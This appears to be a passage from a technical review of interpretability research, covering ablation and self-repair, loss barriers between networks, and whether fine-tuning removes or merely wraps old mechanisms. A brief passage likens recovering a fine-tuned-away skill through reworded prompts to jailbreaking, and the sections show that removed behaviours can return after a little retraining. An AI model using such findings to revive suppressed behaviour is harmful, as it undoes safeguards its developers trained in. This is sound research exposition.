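Two papers from 2026 disagree about how the same GPT-2 circuit works. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats the backup heads as dormant parts that take over when the main heads are ablated. Ablating the three main heads changed the margin between the two names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Ablating them together with the eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

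To find such backups, the researchers ablated each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and ranked the heads by how much their effect grew. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The researchers then searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for sets that disturbed the output about as much as the main heads did. When they removed these sets instead of the main heads, the 94% fell to about 40%, slightly worse than guessing. Holding the identified heads at their original outputs after removing the main heads also sharply reduced the margin, so the increase in those heads' activity did support the answer.

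If this account is right, the behaviour is robust to damage because the network has backup parts that can produce it. Anyone who wanted to remove the behaviour would have to find these backups as well as the parts that are normally active.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue instead that most of the apparent response was already present. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for slightly over half of the effect on the verdict. They then varied the core's activation gradually instead of just removing it.

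They describe the change as a dose, λ. At λ = 1 the core has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has its value for the opposite statement, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between. If the two values are a and a′, setting the core to v gives

λ = (2v − a − a′)/(a − a′).

The formula shows why ordinary ablations can be hard to compare. If a neuron's value is 6 for a true statement and 2 for its false partner, setting it to zero gives the true statement a dose of −2. If the values are 6 and 5, the same ablation gives a dose of −11. Both ablations push the neuron well past its value for the false statement, rather than just removing the signal. Replacing the neuron's value with an average or with one from another prompt also gives different doses to different pairs.

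If later components were dormant backups, one would expect their contributions to stay flat until the signal became weak enough, then rise. Ahmad and colleagues found an almost straight line between λ = −1 and λ = 1:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

E is a component's contribution to the correct verdict, and γ is a fixed measure of how it responds to the core. Of the 81 neurons and other directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 16 had positive slopes and passed the core's signal on, while the other 52 had negative slopes and acted as counterweights, opposing it. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two others to within about 9% of the range. Slopes also tended to be steeper for components whose input weights lined up more closely with the core's output weights, which suggests that the connections exist before any ablation.

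A counterweight can look like a backup even if it has no information of its own about the answer. For example, a counterweight with own = 0 and γ = −2 contributes −2 in the intact model. It contributes 0 if the core's signal disappears and +2 if the signal reverses, because it then opposes a signal for the wrong answer. In an ablation study, it would appear to compensate for the damage, even though its response to the core never changed.

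On this account, the network may have no second copy of the behaviour. The core's direct effect was larger than its net contribution because the counterweights cancelled part of it, and ablation measured the net contribution. Real redundancy is still possible, and a dose of 0 can be used to look for it. At that dose, the core has the same value for both statements, so any support for the correct verdict has to come from elsewhere in the network.

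The two accounts overlap, since the same head can fit both. A head with own = 2 and γ = −2 contributes nothing in the intact model and 2 when the signal is gone. Gong and colleagues' test classifies this head as a dormant backup, while Ahmad and colleagues' test classifies it as a counterweight. The failure of the random sets does not refute Ahmad and colleagues either, because their dose measures the change in one particular signal, not the overall size of the disturbance.

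The straight-line response is good evidence against a sudden switch, but only for moderate doses. The response levels off beyond λ = −1, where many ablations fall. Most of the evidence also comes from one true-or-false task. In GPT-2, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, all as counterweights.

### Self-repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured both kinds of response in the name task. They separated the heads known to suppress the leading answer from all the other components, then calculated

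remaining damage = removed contribution − released suppression − backup response − normalization.

When the ten most important heads in GPT-2 XL were ablated, the network restored 0.97 of the lost margin. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, the other components for 0.51, and normalization for the rest. The suppressing heads had originally lowered the margin by only 0.41, which limited how much weaker suppression could restore. With twenty or more heads ablated, the backup response was at least twice as large.

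Released suppression is therefore only part of the explanation. However, Gupta and colleagues count every change in the other components as backup, so some of that 0.51 could come from counterweights they hadn't identified. Their method measures how much those components restore, but not whether they were dormant beforehand.

They also compared models from the Pythia family, which were trained on the same data in the same order. When ablation removed a direct contribution of 0.5, the model with 410 million weights restored about 0.55, slightly more than it had lost. The model with 12 billion weights still had a loss of about 0.38. The smaller model had much more suppression to release, about 1.1 compared with 0.2, and its other attention heads also made up for more of what remained.

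This may be because the smaller models first favour the right name too strongly and then reduce that preference in later layers. In the four smaller models, the margin rose above its final value partway through the network and then fell, while in the two largest it was highest at the end. If the larger models need less correction, their later layers push less against the right name, so there is less of that push to remove when part of the network is damaged.

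This matters outside ablation experiments because companies often compress models by storing the weights less precisely. When Gupta and colleagues crudely compressed ten heads of the smallest model this way, the heads' contribution fell by 1.70 but the margin fell by only 0.54. Larger models again restored less of the loss, so compression that does little harm to a small model may harm a large one much more.

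## Can the weights move between mechanisms while training loss stays low?

A network's weights can often move from one mechanism to another without raising the training loss, but the path usually has to curve, and ordinary training may never follow it. We need to look at how the loss changes as the weights move to tell how firmly training has fixed a mechanism. A model with only two weights is enough to show the main points.

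### Two features that always agree

Suppose every training example has two features, x₁ and x₂, which both equal the label y, and y is either 1 or −1. The model outputs

f = a·x₁ + b·x₂,

and its decision is the sign of f. On the training data, f equals (a + b)y, so the squared loss is (a + b − 1)². Every pair of weights with a + b = 1 therefore has zero loss. At a = 1 and b = 0 the model relies only on x₁, and at a = 0 and b = 1 it relies only on x₂.

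For an input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the output is a − b, which equals 2a − 1 when a + b = 1. As a falls from 1 to 0 along this line, the training loss stays at zero, but the decision flips at a = 1/2.

The starting weights determine which point on the line gradient descent reaches. Because the features agree on every training example, each update changes a and b by the same amount, and a − b keeps its starting value. From a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, both weights rise by 0.3, and the trained model follows x₂ whenever the features conflict. With the starting values swapped, it follows x₁.

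Now let a share p of the training examples have conflicting features, with x₁ giving the label. The loss becomes

L = (1 − p)(a + b − 1)² + p(a − b − 1)²,

and on the line a + b = 1 it reduces to 4p(1 − a)².

| a | Output for x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 | Loss, p = 0 | Loss, p = 0.01 | Loss, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
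| 0.25 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.225 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.4 |

The loss equals p at the point where the decision flips. Any model that doesn't follow x₁ has a loss of at least p, because a − b ≤ 0 makes the second term of L at least p. With 1% conflicting examples, a training loss of 0.005 therefore guarantees that the model follows x₁, but a loss of 0.02 does not. As p grows, the weights have less room to move at a given training loss. The local learning coefficient measures this kind of freedom in larger networks.

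A small p also makes the correction slow. Gradient descent closes the gap in a + b at a rate proportional to 1 − p, and the gap in a − b at a rate proportional to p. With p = 0.01, the second gap closes 99 times more slowly, so the model can fit nearly all its training data long before the conflicting examples have changed its rule.

### Straight and curved paths

Nobody can draw the low-loss region of a network with millions of weights, so researchers take two minimizers and look for a path between them. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two complete lists of weights. Lubana and colleagues call them mode connected along a path if the loss at every point is no higher than the weighted average of the losses at the two ends. Linear mode connectivity is the special case of a straight line,

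θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂, with t from 0 to 1.

If the loss rises along the line, the height of the rise is the loss barrier. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, give the usual formula:

barrier = max over t of L(θ(t)) − ½(L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)).

The simplest curved path is quadratic:

θ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ₁₂ + t²θ₂.

The extra list of weights, θ₁₂, bends the path away from the straight line. Researchers train θ₁₂ to lower the loss at points sampled along the path, so the resulting path depends on the data they use.

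In a second toy model, a network outputs u·v·x and should output x. The weights u = v = 1 work, and so do u = v = −1. Halfway along the straight line between them, both weights are 0, so the output is 0. A curve doesn't help, because u still has to pass through 0 on its way from 1 to −1, and the output is then 0 whatever v is.

Adding a second pair of weights, so that the output is (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂)x, creates a path around the barrier, although the straight line still crosses it. The first pair starts at 1 and the second at 0. If u₁ = v₁ = √(1 − s) and u₂ = v₂ = √s, the output stays exactly x as s grows from 0 to 1 and the second pair replaces the first. The first pair can then grow back with negative signs while the second shrinks to 0.

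Lubana and colleagues prove a general version of this for networks with different mechanisms. With enough parameters, a continuous low-loss path joins any two minimizers, even if one relies on shape and the other on background. They take most of the argument from an earlier theorem by Berfin Simsek and colleagues, which requires only one more unit per layer than the minimum needed to fit the data perfectly, plus some conditions on the units. That theorem doesn't depend on which features the networks use, so it also applies to networks with different mechanisms. It doesn't guarantee that the path is simple.

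Without the spare units, the low-loss region can split into separate pieces. According to *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), training with two different optimizers (procedures for turning gradients into weight updates) can then end in different pieces, with a barrier of higher loss between them.

Experiments on wider networks usually find a low-loss path. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) connected two networks, trained separately on addition modulo 97, by a path along which loss stayed below 0.0015 and accuracy stayed above 99.85%. Based on such results, the paper conjectures that all low-loss solutions to this task form one connected region.

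### Images with a planted cue

To find out whether such paths also join different mechanisms, Lubana and colleagues needed networks whose mechanisms they knew. They added artificial cues to standard image collections:

- In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they placed a box of 3 × 3 pixels whose position gave away the class.
- In CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the box's colour gave the first digit of the class number and its position gave the second.
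- In a set called Dominoes, they joined each CIFAR-10 photograph to a picture of clothing that always went with the same class.

Networks tend to learn the easiest feature that predicts the label, so a network trained on images with such a cue depends on it. If every training image has a correct cue, the network ignores the photograph altogether. A network trained without cues can use only the photograph.

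Four versions of the test images separate these two kinds of network.

| Test images | Network that relies on the photograph | Network that relies only on the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Cue present | accurate | accurate |
| Cue removed | accurate | near chance |
| Cue randomised | accurate | near chance |
| Photograph randomised, cue kept | near chance | accurate |

One network that Lubana and colleagues trained on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images without boxes fits the middle column closely. It wasn't a good classifier, scoring 47.4%, 47.5% and 47.5% on the first three sets, but its accuracy fell to 9.7% on the last, where guessing would give 10%.

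The formal definition of mechanistic similarity generalises this test. Lubana and colleagues treat each image as the product of independent factors, such as the object and the position of the box. A network is invariant to a factor if giving that factor random values leaves its average loss unchanged. Write I(θ) for the set of factors to which the network with weights θ is invariant. Two networks are then mechanistically similar if

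I(θ₁) = I(θ₂).

Testing one factor at a time is enough, because a network that is invariant to each of two factors is also invariant to changing both together. The factors' independence matters because otherwise one change could turn an object clockwise and another could turn it back, and the two together might have no effect even on a network that responds to each.

The definition is rather coarse when applied strictly. In the two-feature model with a + b = 1, randomising x₂ raises the loss to 2(1 − a)², and randomising x₁ raises it to 2a². Models with a = 0.9 and a = 0.1 are therefore not invariant to either feature, so the definition counts them as similar, even though they make opposite decisions whenever the features conflict. Accuracy distinguishes them, because randomising x₂ never changes a decision when a = 0.9. Lubana and colleagues mostly plot accuracy, but their reason is that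 loss can grow without limit, which makes the graphs hard to read.

They then looked for paths between networks trained with the cue and networks trained without it, using two common image-network designs, VGG-13 and ResNet-18. They easily found quadratic paths along which loss stayed low. Loss rose partway along straight paths, even after they reordered the units of one network to match the other. Networks at different points along the curved paths responded differently to the altered test images, so reliance on the cue changed while performance on the original kind of image held up. Loss along a curve fitted on one kind of image didn't stay low on the others.

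Lubana and colleagues also report that no path kept the loss low on all four test sets. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because a network that relies on the cue has a high loss when the cue is random, so the loss is already high where the path starts.

### Does a barrier mean that the mechanisms differ?

From these results, Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two minimizers must use different mechanisms if no straight low-loss line joins them, even after allowing for symmetries of the network. If this is true, anyone could compare two networks' mechanisms without knowing which features to test.

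Different mechanisms don't always produce a barrier. In the two-feature model, the loss is zero all along the straight line from a = 1 to a = 0, although the two ends rely on different features. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also cautions that two networks with no barrier between them don't necessarily share a mechanism.

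Lubana and colleagues do have a proof for a simplified setting, a network with one hidden layer whose output is the average of its units' activations. Each unit replaces negative numbers with zero. The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose a straight line has zero loss throughout, so that the output for each training input is constant along it. As the weights move along the line, each unit's activation is either straight or bends upward where the unit switches on or off. Upward bends can't cancel each other, so no unit switches. The two networks must therefore have the same units active on every training input.
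2. Gradient descent picks out the simplest feature that predicts the label. "Simple" here refers to how many straight pieces a network needs to separate the classes by that feature.
3. Features of different complexity need different patterns of active units. No reordering of the units makes the patterns match, so a barrier must separate a network that uses the simple feature from one that uses the complex one.

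The theorem shows that different mechanisms imply a barrier, which is the converse of the conjecture that a barrier implies different mechanisms. Lubana and colleagues regard the theorem as verifying the conjecture in this setting, but it doesn't exclude a barrier between two networks with the same mechanism. Their experiments support the conjecture a little more, because in the networks they trained, a straight low-loss line joined pairs that used the same feature, though for the complex feature only after reordering.

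The two-feature model is an exception to the theorem because its features are equally simple, and the proof covers only features of different complexity. Lubana and colleagues argue that such exceptions rarely arise in practice, because gradient descent would learn all equally simple features at once. In the two-feature model, this happens if training starts from a = b = 0, which leads to a = b = 1/2, but not if the starting weights are unequal.

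The conjecture depends heavily on the phrase "allowing for symmetries". A symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the network's function unchanged. In the Pizza algorithm, the outputs of two units receiving x and −x add up to |x|. If one network gives its first unit the incoming weight 1 and its second −1, and another network does the reverse, both compute |x| in the same way. Halfway between the two networks, both weights are 0 and so is the output, which creates a barrier even though the networks differ only in the order of their units.

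Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that, after the right reordering of neurons, a straight low-loss line joins any two networks that gradient descent finds. Given Lubana and colleagues' findings, this seems to hold only for networks with similar mechanisms. Both ideas are hard to test because finding the best reordering is computationally intractable, so researchers rely on approximate methods. If a loss barrier remains, the method may have missed a reordering that would remove it.

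Barriers often remain after the neurons are reordered. Kiss and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-20 image networks at each of several widths, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. Large barriers persisted at the standard width and at twice that width. The narrower networks may have learned more varied mechanisms, since Huang and Rajan found that narrower recurrent networks were less alike. But Kiss and colleagues did not plant different cues in these networks or test which features they used. A barrier between two separately trained networks of ordinary size is therefore weak evidence that their mechanisms differ.

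The height of the barrier between two networks is also not enough, alone, to tell whether they share a mechanism. *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity* (2024) derives an approximation in which the barrier grows with the distance between the two solutions, and distance counts more in directions where the loss curves sharply. Under this approximation, two networks with the same mechanism could have a higher barrier between them than two networks with different mechanisms that lie closer together.

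### Text classifiers with different heuristics

Networks that start from the same pretrained weights allow a fairer test because their units already correspond to one another. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) compared text classifiers made by fine-tuning BERT, an early language model, with only the random seed changed. The classifiers fell into clusters that used different rules.

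The main task, MNLI, is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. "The cat was scared by the dog" follows from "The dog scared the cat", but "The dog was scared by the cat" does not. A model that only checks whether the sentences share words would accept both. The diagnostic set HANS contains such misleading pairs. The researchers used similar tests for two other tasks: deciding whether two questions mean the same thing and whether a sentence is grammatical.

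Juneja and colleagues compared pairs of models by using familiar examples to measure the highest barrier on any part of the straight line between them. They then grouped models with low barriers between them, without using the diagnostic sets.

| Task and measure | Familiar data: larger cluster | Familiar data: smaller cluster | Diagnostic data: larger cluster | Diagnostic data: smaller cluster |
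|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (accuracy) | 0.844 | 0.839 | 0.301 | 0.096 |
| Same question (F1 score) | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| Grammaticality (correlation) | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.537 | 0.576 |

The result is clearest for the inference models. The two clusters were almost equally accurate on familiar sentences, but the larger one was three times as accurate on pairs with misleading shared words. Its accuracy on those pairs was still only 30%, well below the 50% that guessing would give, so both clusters relied heavily on word overlap. The 12 models in the smaller cluster did better on other misleading pairs, in which the second sentence is a grammatical part of the first. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the larger cluster uses sentence structure, sometimes wrongly, while the smaller one treats sentences more like unordered collections of words.

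Reordering the units doesn't explain these barriers, because a matching algorithm left every unit where it was. As with the image networks, curved paths with nearly constant loss on familiar sentences joined the two clusters. Loss on the misleading pairs peaked partway along these paths, so the low-loss region contains models that depend on word overlap more than the models at either end do.

The evidence from the other tasks is weaker. The grammaticality result rests on a single outlier among 48 models. For the question task, cluster membership was more closely related to performance on familiar data than to performance on the diagnostic set, so the clusters may partly reflect how good the models are overall. Plain distance between the weights also predicted the inference models' behaviour well, so it is unclear whether the barrier itself is what matters.

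RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but longer pretraining. Its fine-tuned copies had barriers of similar size but no clear clusters, and they did much better on the misleading pairs. The pattern of barriers across many BERT models identified two groups with different rules, but a single barrier of the same height wouldn't have been enough to infer that two models follow different rules.

### Barriers between large language models

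Separately trained language models usually have very high barriers between them, and recent work suggests that differences in their mechanisms account for very little of this height. Transformers have many more symmetries than simpler networks. For example, an attention head computes its attention weights from the product of two lists of numbers, called the query and the key, so doubling every query and halving every key leaves the product unchanged. Rotating the entire residual stream also leaves the model's output unchanged, as long as every component that reads from it or adds to it is rotated in the same way.

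*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) extended network alignment to symmetries of this kind. Li and Shen (2026) scaled up the approach in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*. They first match the two models' weights with a standard method, then train additional transformations of both models to lower the loss along the line between them. None of the transformations changes what either model computes. The table gives the loss barriers.

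| Model | Number of weights | No alignment | Standard weight matching | Li and Shen's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million | 9.89 | 8.17 | 0.86 |
| Pythia | 160 million | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 410 million | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.37 |
| Pythia | 1 billion | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |

In the largest model shown, the barrier without alignment is 4.60, which means that the typical probability of the correct next token falls by a factor of about 100. With alignment, the barrier is 0.23, and the probability falls by only about a fifth. The barrier also stayed low for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, but it was considerably higher for OLMo-7B, a model of similar size. Li and Shen suspect that this is due to differences in training data, starting weights or the course of training.

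These results weaken the inference that two models use different mechanisms because there is a barrier between them before alignment. Rotating a model's residual stream gives the same model in different coordinates, but the straight line between the original and rotated weights could still have a large barrier. Lubana and colleagues had expected symmetries other than reordering to be unimportant for networks that ordinary training finds, but in these transformers those symmetries accounted for most of the barrier.

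The remaining 0.23 could come from a difference in mechanism, imperfect alignment, or both. Li and Shen measured loss, not which features or circuits the models use, and the two-feature model shows that even a barrier of zero would not have settled that.

### Low-loss paths that training does not follow

Further training may not take the weights along a low-loss path even when one exists. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025) found that image networks drifted back toward the ends of such paths even though the loss along them was nearly flat.

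They explain the drift with a valley whose floor is level but whose walls are steeper in some places than in others. Let y be the position along the valley, x the distance from its centre, and ½g(y)x² the loss. The loss is zero wherever x = 0, so nothing pulls a perfectly steady point along the floor. But gradient descent normally estimates each update from a small batch of examples, and the resulting noise keeps pushing the weights up the walls. Where the walls are steeper, the same displacement costs more. On average this produces a force along the valley proportional to

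−T · g′(y)/g(y),

where T is the strength of the noise. The weights drift toward the part of the valley with the gentlest walls.

Di Carlo and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds and constructed low-loss paths between them. The loss along a path was often lower than at its ends, but the curvature, which corresponds to how steep the walls are, rose sharply between the ends. They then placed networks partway along one path and continued training, returning the weights to the path after every 15 updates. The networks moved back to the nearer end, even where the loss rose slightly along the way. They moved faster with smaller batches and larger updates, both of which increase the noise.

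Without the restriction to the path, training left it, so the experiment isolates one force among several. Di Carlo and colleagues also trained two copies of a network together before giving each its own order of examples. The longer the copies had trained together, the lower the loss barrier on the straight line between the finished networks. A rise in curvature remained even after the barrier had mostly disappeared.

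Di Carlo and colleagues speculate that such differences in curvature might keep training away from solutions that fit the training data but fail on new inputs. But their networks differed only in their random seeds or the order of their examples, and they did not check which features each network used. In the two-feature model with p = 0, the loss is equally steep on either side of the line at every point, so noise of this kind would not bias the weights toward either x₁ or x₂.

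## Does fine-tuning replace a mechanism or leave it in place?

Fine-tuning at ordinary learning rates usually leaves the old mechanism in place. Outputs on the new data change quickly, but the old computation often still runs on other inputs, or comes back after a little retraining. Large updates or very long training can destroy it. Reinforcement learning is harder to judge, because it can also build procedures that the original model almost never used.

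### Fine-tuning on images without the cue

Lubana and colleagues tested whether further training on images without a spurious cue would stop a network from relying on that cue. They trained ResNet-18 networks on 47,500 images, 60% to 90% of which carried a planted cue, and kept 2,500 images without cues for fine-tuning.

The experiment compared three methods. Plain fine-tuning updates every weight, at a medium or small learning rate (which sets how far each update moves the weights). Last-layer retraining replaces the final layer with a randomly initialized one and trains only that layer. The third method retrains the last layer, then fine-tunes the whole network. The table gives accuracy in percent for CIFAR-10 networks trained on data in which 60% of the images contained the cue, a small box.

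| Method | No cue | Correct cue | Random cue | Random photograph, cue kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, medium rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Fine-tuning, small rate | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Last-layer retraining | 71.6 | 95.1 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
| Last layer, then all layers | 70.6 | 88.1 | 21.0 | 70.7 |

The fine-tuned network still relied on the box when it was present. It got 83.4% right when the photograph was random and only the box matched the label. Its accuracy was 75.7% on images without the box, far above the 47.5% from training on the clean images alone, but fell to 23.6% when the box was in a random position.

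By a rough estimate, the box still decided the answer on about 80% of the images. Suppose the network follows the box on a share q of the images and otherwise classifies the photograph with its usual 75.7% accuracy. A random box is right one time in ten, so accuracy would be 0.1q + 0.757(1 − q), which equals 0.236 when q is about 0.79. The test with random photographs gives about 0.82.

The two-feature model suggests why the cue's influence survives. If the cue, x₂, is absent from the fine-tuning data, its value is 0 and the output is just a·x₁. Gradient descent raises a until the answers are right, but the gradient for b is proportional to x₂, so b doesn't change. When the cue reappears, it has the same influence as before. Whether it outweighs x₁ when the two conflict depends on how large b was to begin with.

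### When fine-tuning does change the mechanism

Lubana and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning did remove the reliance on the cue when the learning rate was large. When the cue correlated perfectly with the label in the original training data, even a small rate was enough. In both cases, a loss barrier separated the original network from the fine-tuned one. With smaller rates and an imperfect cue, there was no barrier, and the two networks responded similarly to the altered images.

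A large learning rate changes the weights so much that the network ignores the cue but also loses much of what it had learned about photographs. The researchers consider this essentially equivalent to training from scratch.

A network trained with a perfect cue, by contrast, has never needed the photograph. It has no way of recognising objects that fine-tuning could reuse, so it has to change a great deal to fit the new images. The same tendency appears with imperfect cues at the medium rate. When the share of CIFAR-10 images with the cue rose from 60% to 90%, accuracy with a random box after fine-tuning rose from 23.6% to 49.6%. Networks that had depended more on the cue thus ended up less dependent on it, though their accuracy without the cue was lower, at 67.2%. At the small rate this didn't happen.

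Last-layer retraining assumes that a network has already learned the right features and only weighs them badly. In these tests it reduced reliance on the box more than fine-tuning did, but random boxes still cut the retrained network's accuracy by about half. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) offers a possible reason. In the networks it examined, earlier layers mostly helped encode the spurious feature, while later layers were responsible for forgetting the useful ones. Where the spurious feature was encoded also varied with the dataset and the type of network. Changing only one layer may therefore fix only part of the problem.

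Sometimes the fine-tuning data also contain the cue a mechanism relies on. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes an attention head that read the text annotations in the corners of chest X-rays. After full fine-tuning, the head still read them in 121 of the 123 images where it had before. This is weaker evidence that mechanisms resist change, because the annotations still correlated with disease in the fine-tuning data, so training would not have discouraged the head from reading them.

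### Connectivity-based fine-tuning

If fine-tuning fails because the weights stay in a region joined to the old solution by a straight low-loss line, one remedy is to push them out of it. Lubana and colleagues built a method on this idea, connectivity-based fine-tuning, which minimises the sum of three terms:

L = L_clean + L_barrier + L_invariance / K,

where K is the number of classes.

L_clean is the ordinary loss on the 2,500 images without cues. It keeps the network accurate on photographs.

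L_barrier is the average over t of |1 − L_cue(θ(t))|, where θ(t) is a random point on the straight line between the new and original weights, most often near the middle, and L_cue is the loss at that point on the original training data. Minimizing this term pushes the loss toward 1, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 37% for the correct class, and so creates a barrier between the two networks. Without the target of 1, training could increase the loss indefinitely.

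L_invariance compares activations in the layer before the output. For each class, it averages the activations on the original training images and on the clean images, then adds up the squared differences between the two averages. The averages differ when the network responds strongly to the cue, so this term pushes the network to ignore the cue. L_invariance doesn't require the same photograph with and without a box.

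The table shows the method's accuracy in percent. Guessing gives 10% on CIFAR-10 and Dominoes and 1% on CIFAR-100.

| Images | Share with cue in training | No cue | Correct cue | Random cue | Random photograph, cue kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.75 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 67.9 | 72.5 | 68.1 | 13.1 |
| Dominoes | 60% | 72.0 | 64.9 | 67.5 | 9.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60% | 42.7 | 65.0 | 36.4 | 14.6 |
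| CIFAR-100 | 90% | 28.5 | 72.9 | 23.2 | 46.0 |

The first row is close to ideal, since the box makes almost no difference and accuracy without it is only 1.6 points lower than after plain fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100, however, a correct cue still raised accuracy from 42.7% to 65.0%, so the results there don't support Lubana and colleagues' description of the resulting representations as completely invariant to the cue. When 90% of the original images had carried the cue, the network got 46% right from the cue alone. This is still a large improvement on fine-tuning at the medium rate, which scored 85.3% on random photographs at the 60% setting.

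With 60% of images carrying the cue, using either the barrier term or the invariance term alone brought CIFAR-10 accuracy with a random cue to about 69%. On CIFAR-100, the barrier term alone gave 36.5%, as good as the full method, while the invariance term alone gave 17.5%.

The barrier term has the side effect of penalising the new network directly for doing well on images with the cue, because some of the random points lie close to that network. On Dominoes with an 80% cue, a network trained without the invariance term was 71.3% accurate on images without the cue but only 20.1% accurate on images with a correct cue. It still depended on the cue, because it had learned to avoid the class the cue indicated.

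Connectivity-based fine-tuning uses the original images with cues as well as the clean ones, while the other methods use only the clean ones, so some of its advantage could come from the extra data. The method also requires someone to know which cue is the problem and to collect images without it.

### Wrappers around old capabilities

The image experiments show that an old mechanism can remain active. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied cases where fine-tuning seems to have removed an ability. They found that fine-tuning had usually added a small transformation, which they call a wrapper, on top of the old computation.

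In their main experiment, Jain and colleagues trained a transformer with about 3 million weights to count letters in strings from an artificial grammar and to do four other kinds of task. In pretraining, most of the counting questions were about the letter a, and 0.1%, 10% or 30% were about b. They then fine-tuned the network for 10,000 steps to count only b, at a tenth or a hundredth of the average pretraining learning rate. In some versions, every fine-tuning string had exactly one more b than a, so the network could get the right answer by counting the a's and using a wrapper to add one.

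When b had been rare in pretraining and the shortcut always worked, the network soon stopped answering questions about a correctly. It learned to answer questions about b, but only on strings where the shortcut held. Jain and colleagues looked for the old skill in three ways:

- They removed the neurons whose removal should most improve counting a. At the small learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons largely restored the old skill, and performance on b fell.
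- They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read a quantity from a network's activations. The probes could usually still recover the number of a's from the middle layers.
- They fine-tuned the network again, this time on counting a, which they call reverse fine-tuning.

The pruning result is the most direct evidence that fine-tuning added a wrapper around the old mechanism. Some improvement on the old task was to be expected, because the researchers chose which neurons to prune by their effect on that task. But pruning a few neurons could hardly create the ability to count, so the rest of the network must still have contained it.

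The results of reverse fine-tuning varied more. The ability to count a returned within 100 to 1,000 steps if b had been common in pretraining, and after about 3,000 if b had been rare. A comparison network that had learned to count b but never a needed about 4,500 steps and a larger learning rate. So when b had been rare, recovering the old skill was faster than learning it for the first time, but not dramatically so.

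The original ability could sometimes be recovered without further training. In another version of the experiment, three symbols all meant "count". Pretraining used the first with every letter and the other two only with a, and fine-tuning then used the first symbol with b. Afterwards, the network could no longer count a's when prompted with the first symbol, but it still counted them perfectly when prompted with either of the others, provided b had been common enough in pretraining. Fine-tuning had changed the network's response to one way of asking the question. Jain and colleagues compare this to jailbreaking, in which a reworded prompt gets a language model to do something its developers trained it not to do.

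They also tested networks whose original mechanism they knew exactly, because a tool called Tracr had translated a hand-written counting program into the weights. After fine-tuning with the shortcut, deleting a single weight could raise accuracy on the old task by more than 60 points. Reverse fine-tuning could restore the old program after fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01, but not after fine-tuning at 0.1, which had erased it. Wrappers therefore result from gentle fine-tuning, as Lubana and colleagues' results on learning rates also suggest.

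### Stories without twists

For a more realistic test, Jain and colleagues pretrained language models with 91 million weights on short children's stories. Each story came with instructions that could call for a feature such as a plot twist. The researchers then tried to remove the models' ability to write twists by fine-tuning them on stories without any. In two other versions, they made the instructions misleading by either adding "twist" to the instructions for stories that had none or replacing "foreshadowing" with "twist".

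Finally, Jain and colleagues fine-tuned every model on stories with twists. The control was a model whose pretraining data contained no twists. The table shows how many of the generated stories contained a twist, according to a classifier that was right 92% of the time. It covers the larger of the two learning rates they used to remove twists.

| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
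|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twist stories removed | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Removed, "twist" added to other instructions | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Removed, "twist" in place of "foreshadowing" | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Control, no twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The second row gives the fairest comparison, because that model and the control both started at 12%. After 30 steps, the fine-tuned model was at 56% and the control at 31%. Leaving out twist stories had hardly suppressed the behaviour, since 44% of the stories from the model trained this way still had a twist at the start. The percentages are noisy, as the third row's drop from 88% to 50% shows, but the loss followed the same pattern. It fell within 30 to 300 steps in the fine-tuned models and never got as low in the control. Probes also found that fine-tuning had removed very little of the information about twists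 from the models' activations.

### Larger language models

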